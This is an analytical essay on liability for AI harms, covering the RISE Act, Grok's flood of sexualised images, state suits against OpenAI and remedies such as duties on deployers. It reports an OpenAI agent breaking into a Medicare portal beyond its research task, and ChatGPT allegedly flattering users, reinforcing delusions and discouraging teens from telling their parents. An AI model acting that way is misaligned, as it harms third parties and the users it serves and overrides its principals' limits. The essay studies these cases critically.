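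Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, relied on the assumption that users can carry the responsibility when she introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on 12 June 2025. The bill would protect developers from lawsuits over their products' errors when licensed professionals use those products to serve clients. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would still have to check what the AI tells them and stand behind their advice, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). The bill covers mistakes rather than misuse, but if licensed professionals can't carry the responsibility for an AI's mistakes, users probably can't carry it in other settings either.

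Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer gets this protection only if it provides:

- a public model card that covers the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards
- a public "model specification", which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's answers
- clear documentation for professionals on how the product is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

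The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety in the specification, but it must give a written reason each time. It must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for any later harm that the missing update causes.

The protection doesn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or use outside professional work, so xAI couldn't use it against Jane Doe 4. Anyone who modifies a model or sells it under their own brand also counts as a developer. A company that retrains an open model for hospitals would have to publish its own documents, even if the original developer had already published some. The White House's proposed shield would require nothing from developers in return.

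Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, whose team advised Lummis's office on the bill, endorsed it only tentatively. According to VentureBeat (2025), he worried that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, perhaps for its riskiest products, or could black out too much of it. He also thought 30 days could be too long to wait for a warning in a crisis. The delay is a weakness because the bill assumes that professionals know what they are using. If a developer learns on 1 March that its product confuses two drugs, a doctor who uses it on 10 March may not know. The patient may be unable to sue the developer unless its silence was reckless.

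The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* opposes the RISE Act and another bill, arguing that they would stop states from passing and enforcing their own AI laws. That claim seems too strong for the RISE Act, which would override only state-law claims against developers over errors in professional use.

More seriously, some patients might get no compensation from anyone. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and its product recommends a dangerous dose. The doctor checks the recommendation as a competent doctor would but misses the mistake. The patient could lose claims against both, because the doctor wasn't negligent and the developer was negligent but not reckless. Professionals may also have less control than the bill assumes. A radiologist who approves hundreds of AI reports a day may not really be checking them.

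The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and the bill tracker LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* page still listed it as "introduced" in April 2026. It was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Anonymous users at scale

Most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos presumably understood what they were doing, and they certainly chose to do it, but finding them and holding them accountable was much harder than establishing that.

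xAI opened Grok's image tools to all users in December 2025, and sexualised pictures, mainly of women, soon flooded X. Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), he had Grok put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect". On 6 January he changed his tone and promised consequences for users who made illegal content, as Maruf (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

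The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The group took a random sample from some 4.6 million Grok images, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. Its estimate that 23,000 images appeared to show children is less certain, because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and somebody had to judge each person's age from a picture. Nearly 30 per cent of the images of children that the group identified were still public on X a week or more later.

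Governments reacted quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. But in February it explained that the Online Safety Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots, and in October it was still publishing updates on the investigation.

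The company began by limiting image generation to paying users. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, later complained that this "simply made that generation profitable". A paywall makes users easier to trace, since most payments lead back to a name, but it doesn't stop them from misusing the tool. On 14 January X said it had prevented Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that users could still make sexualised images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok.

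Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November. They argue mainly that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, so the states may not need to establish whether Grok or its users "made" the images. Virginia quotes published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent". The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, still blames users. It said they had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that the authorities should prosecute them.

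### How many users faced consequences

Few of them did, according to the company's own figures. In its July complaint against the South Carolina man, xAI linked its reports of child abuse material to at least 244 arrests in 2026. That is about one arrest for every 214 accounts it had suspended. It gave no figure for people punished for sexualising adults, although more than 99 per cent of the estimated 3 million images appeared to show adults.

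Accounts aren't people, so this ratio is only a rough guide. A better estimate comes from an April letter to the Senate by Fernández (2026), who handles xAI's government affairs in the Americas. Fernández wrote that xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. xAI sent about 135,000 reports in 2025, which suggests nearly five per user. If the same was true in 2026, the 73,604 reports in the complaint concerned about 15,000 people, and police had arrested roughly one in 60 of them. The share may be smaller, because Fernández put the number of reports in 2026 at more than 127,000 by 22 April, which doesn't fit the lower figure that xAI gave in July. Some arrests may come later, though, and some of the users live in other countries or did nothing illegal. Still, one in 60 is far below the one in ten in the earlier worked example, where the threat of damages failed to deter the attacker.

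For a long time, police couldn't look for most of these users because xAI's reports contained too little information about them. The national center raised this with xAI's staff in 2025, but xAI sent the reports again with locations and other details only after the center went to X Corp., according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). By August 2026, xAI's reports included names, dates of birth, email addresses, internet addresses and, for generated images, information about the prompts, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

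The improvement may not have reached every case. Fernández told the Senate that all of xAI's reports in 2026 contained the fuller information, and that xAI had added internet addresses. But Jane Doe 4's lawyers say xAI reported her stepfather in February without including an internet address. The two accounts conflict unless something unusual happened in her case.

Sending more reports doesn't necessarily help either. Amazon's staff reviewed the company's 1.1 million reports from 2025 and found that 99.6 per cent were false alarms.

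xAI has tried to make some users pay as well. It has brought at least three federal suits against people it accuses of abusing Grok. In the South Carolina case, Techdirt reports, it relies on a clause in its terms of service that supposedly obliges the man to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company. If he turns out to be judgment-proof, the clause will be worth little. A claim in London's High Court, which The Next Web contrasts with this suit, tests whether xAI itself has to answer for what users make.

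### Children and people in crisis

Some people who misuse AI are children. A Pennsylvania mother told Silverman that a boy at her teenage daughter's school had allegedly used the app Movely to make sexualised videos of her daughter and four other girls. The authorities charged him with harassment and offered him a diversion programme, which usually lets a young offender avoid a conviction. It makes sense to expect less of a teenager than of an adult, but the videos harm the girls just as much.

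In other cases the user gets hurt. In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia sued it in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but Arizona's are Republicans. The company also faces dozens of private suits.

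The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and coached some of them to kill themselves. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that Arizona says ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents or friends. The states argue that OpenAI could have foreseen all this.

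If they are right, user responsibility fails before anyone has to trace the user or collect damages. A 14-year-old, or an adult who has lost touch with reality, doesn't understand the risk as the informed adult in *Kennedy* was supposed to, and the product may also worsen their understanding.

The states also allege that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. A sane adult who plans a shooting is to blame for it no matter how much the chatbot helped, though OpenAI might share the blame if it ignored obvious warning signs.

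OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune points out that all of the allegations may predate that release, but the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the teen protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers.

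OpenAI is right that rules for one company wouldn't achieve much if teenagers could switch to another chatbot. The law also can't treat children as a rare exception among users. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children in the UK are more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that both use them for companionship.

### Agents that do what nobody asked

The eight states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into other organisations. One of these incidents shows how hard it can be to say who the user is.

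Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

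OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, personal information or passwords. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the incident may also have affected three other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

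Whoever set the task had asked for research, not a break-in. OpenAI had billions of runs to review, so perhaps nobody there looked at this one until months later. But OpenAI had built the model, run it and given it the task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Anyone who thinks users should answer for what they do with AI should therefore hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in.

It would be much harder to hold the user responsible if a customer had set the same task. Imagine a health economist who asks an agent for figures on medical spending and goes to bed. She knows the figures may be wrong, but she has no reason to think the agent will commit a crime to get them, and she can't stop it while she is asleep. OpenAI could find her through her account, and she might be able to pay something. It would still be unfair to make her pay, because she neither understood the risk nor controlled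 the agent.

The victim may not be able to find anyone responsible, either. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, but Services Australia seems to have learned of the break-in only when OpenAI emailed it 83 days later. If the agent had been an open model running on somebody's own computer, nobody would have reviewed its past runs and alerted the agency.

### What could repair the failures

Better information, identity checks, insurance and duties on deployers could each make up for some of what users lack. The table shows roughly how much each would help.

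| Who the user is | Better information | Identity checks | Insurance | Duties on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Helps a lot if it comes promptly | Little need, as licences already do this | Pays if the doctor was negligent | Immediate warnings about new faults |
| An anonymous maker of sexual images | Does little, as most users know it is wrong | Help police find the user | Rarely covers deliberate harm | Blocking the images and keeping useful records |
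| A child or someone in crisis | Does little | Can identify children, but not adults in crisis | Can compensate families after the harm | Safer settings and a procedure for emergencies |
| Someone whose agent breaks the law | Helps with risks the developer knows about | Could show whose agent it was | Works fairly well, as the harm is accidental | Limits on what the agent can reach |

Identity checks affect far more innocent people than guilty ones. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by March 2026, while xAI had reported some tens of thousands of users. Checking everyone's identity would also discourage people with good reasons for privacy, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner. Companies would intrude less if they kept the information they already have and gave it to police when the law requires. xAI says it keeps the data behind its reports for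 12 months.

An identity check for an AI agent could be a label on its traffic identifying the company running it. A website that noticed something odd could then contact the company straight away. A label wouldn't have helped Services Australia much, though, because the agency apparently hadn't noticed anything.

Insurance is better suited to accidents caused by agents than to deliberate misuse, because insurers are used to covering accidents. It makes more sense to require insurance of deployers than of people like the economist. A deployer can limit what its agents do, and an insurer can lower its premium in return, but the economist can't judge the risk well enough to know how much cover to buy.

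Duties on the deployer would often prevent the most harm, because they can work without relying on the user. The agent in Australia failed to get into one organisation's non-public data before it broke into another's. If OpenAI's systems had stopped it after the first attempt and referred the decision to a person, the breach might not have happened. X could change what Grok's account would do for everyone at once, while police had to investigate one user at a time. Lawsuits can lead to duties like these. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune.

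These duties also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. A chatbot that treats every user as a possible child in crisis would annoy most adults, and some would switch to a less restricted one. A separate version for teenagers avoids part of this problem, but only if the company can tell which users are teenagers.

Most of these repairs depend on somebody running a service, so they don't work for people who run an open model at home. Hosting sites could check who downloads a model, but anyone who downloads it can pass copies to others. The position is a little better for agents, because a business that runs an open agent on its own machines can decide which networks and passwords the agent may use, and the law could require the business to carry insurance. A hobbyist has the same control in principle, but may not know how to use it and may be unable to pay for any damage the agent causes.
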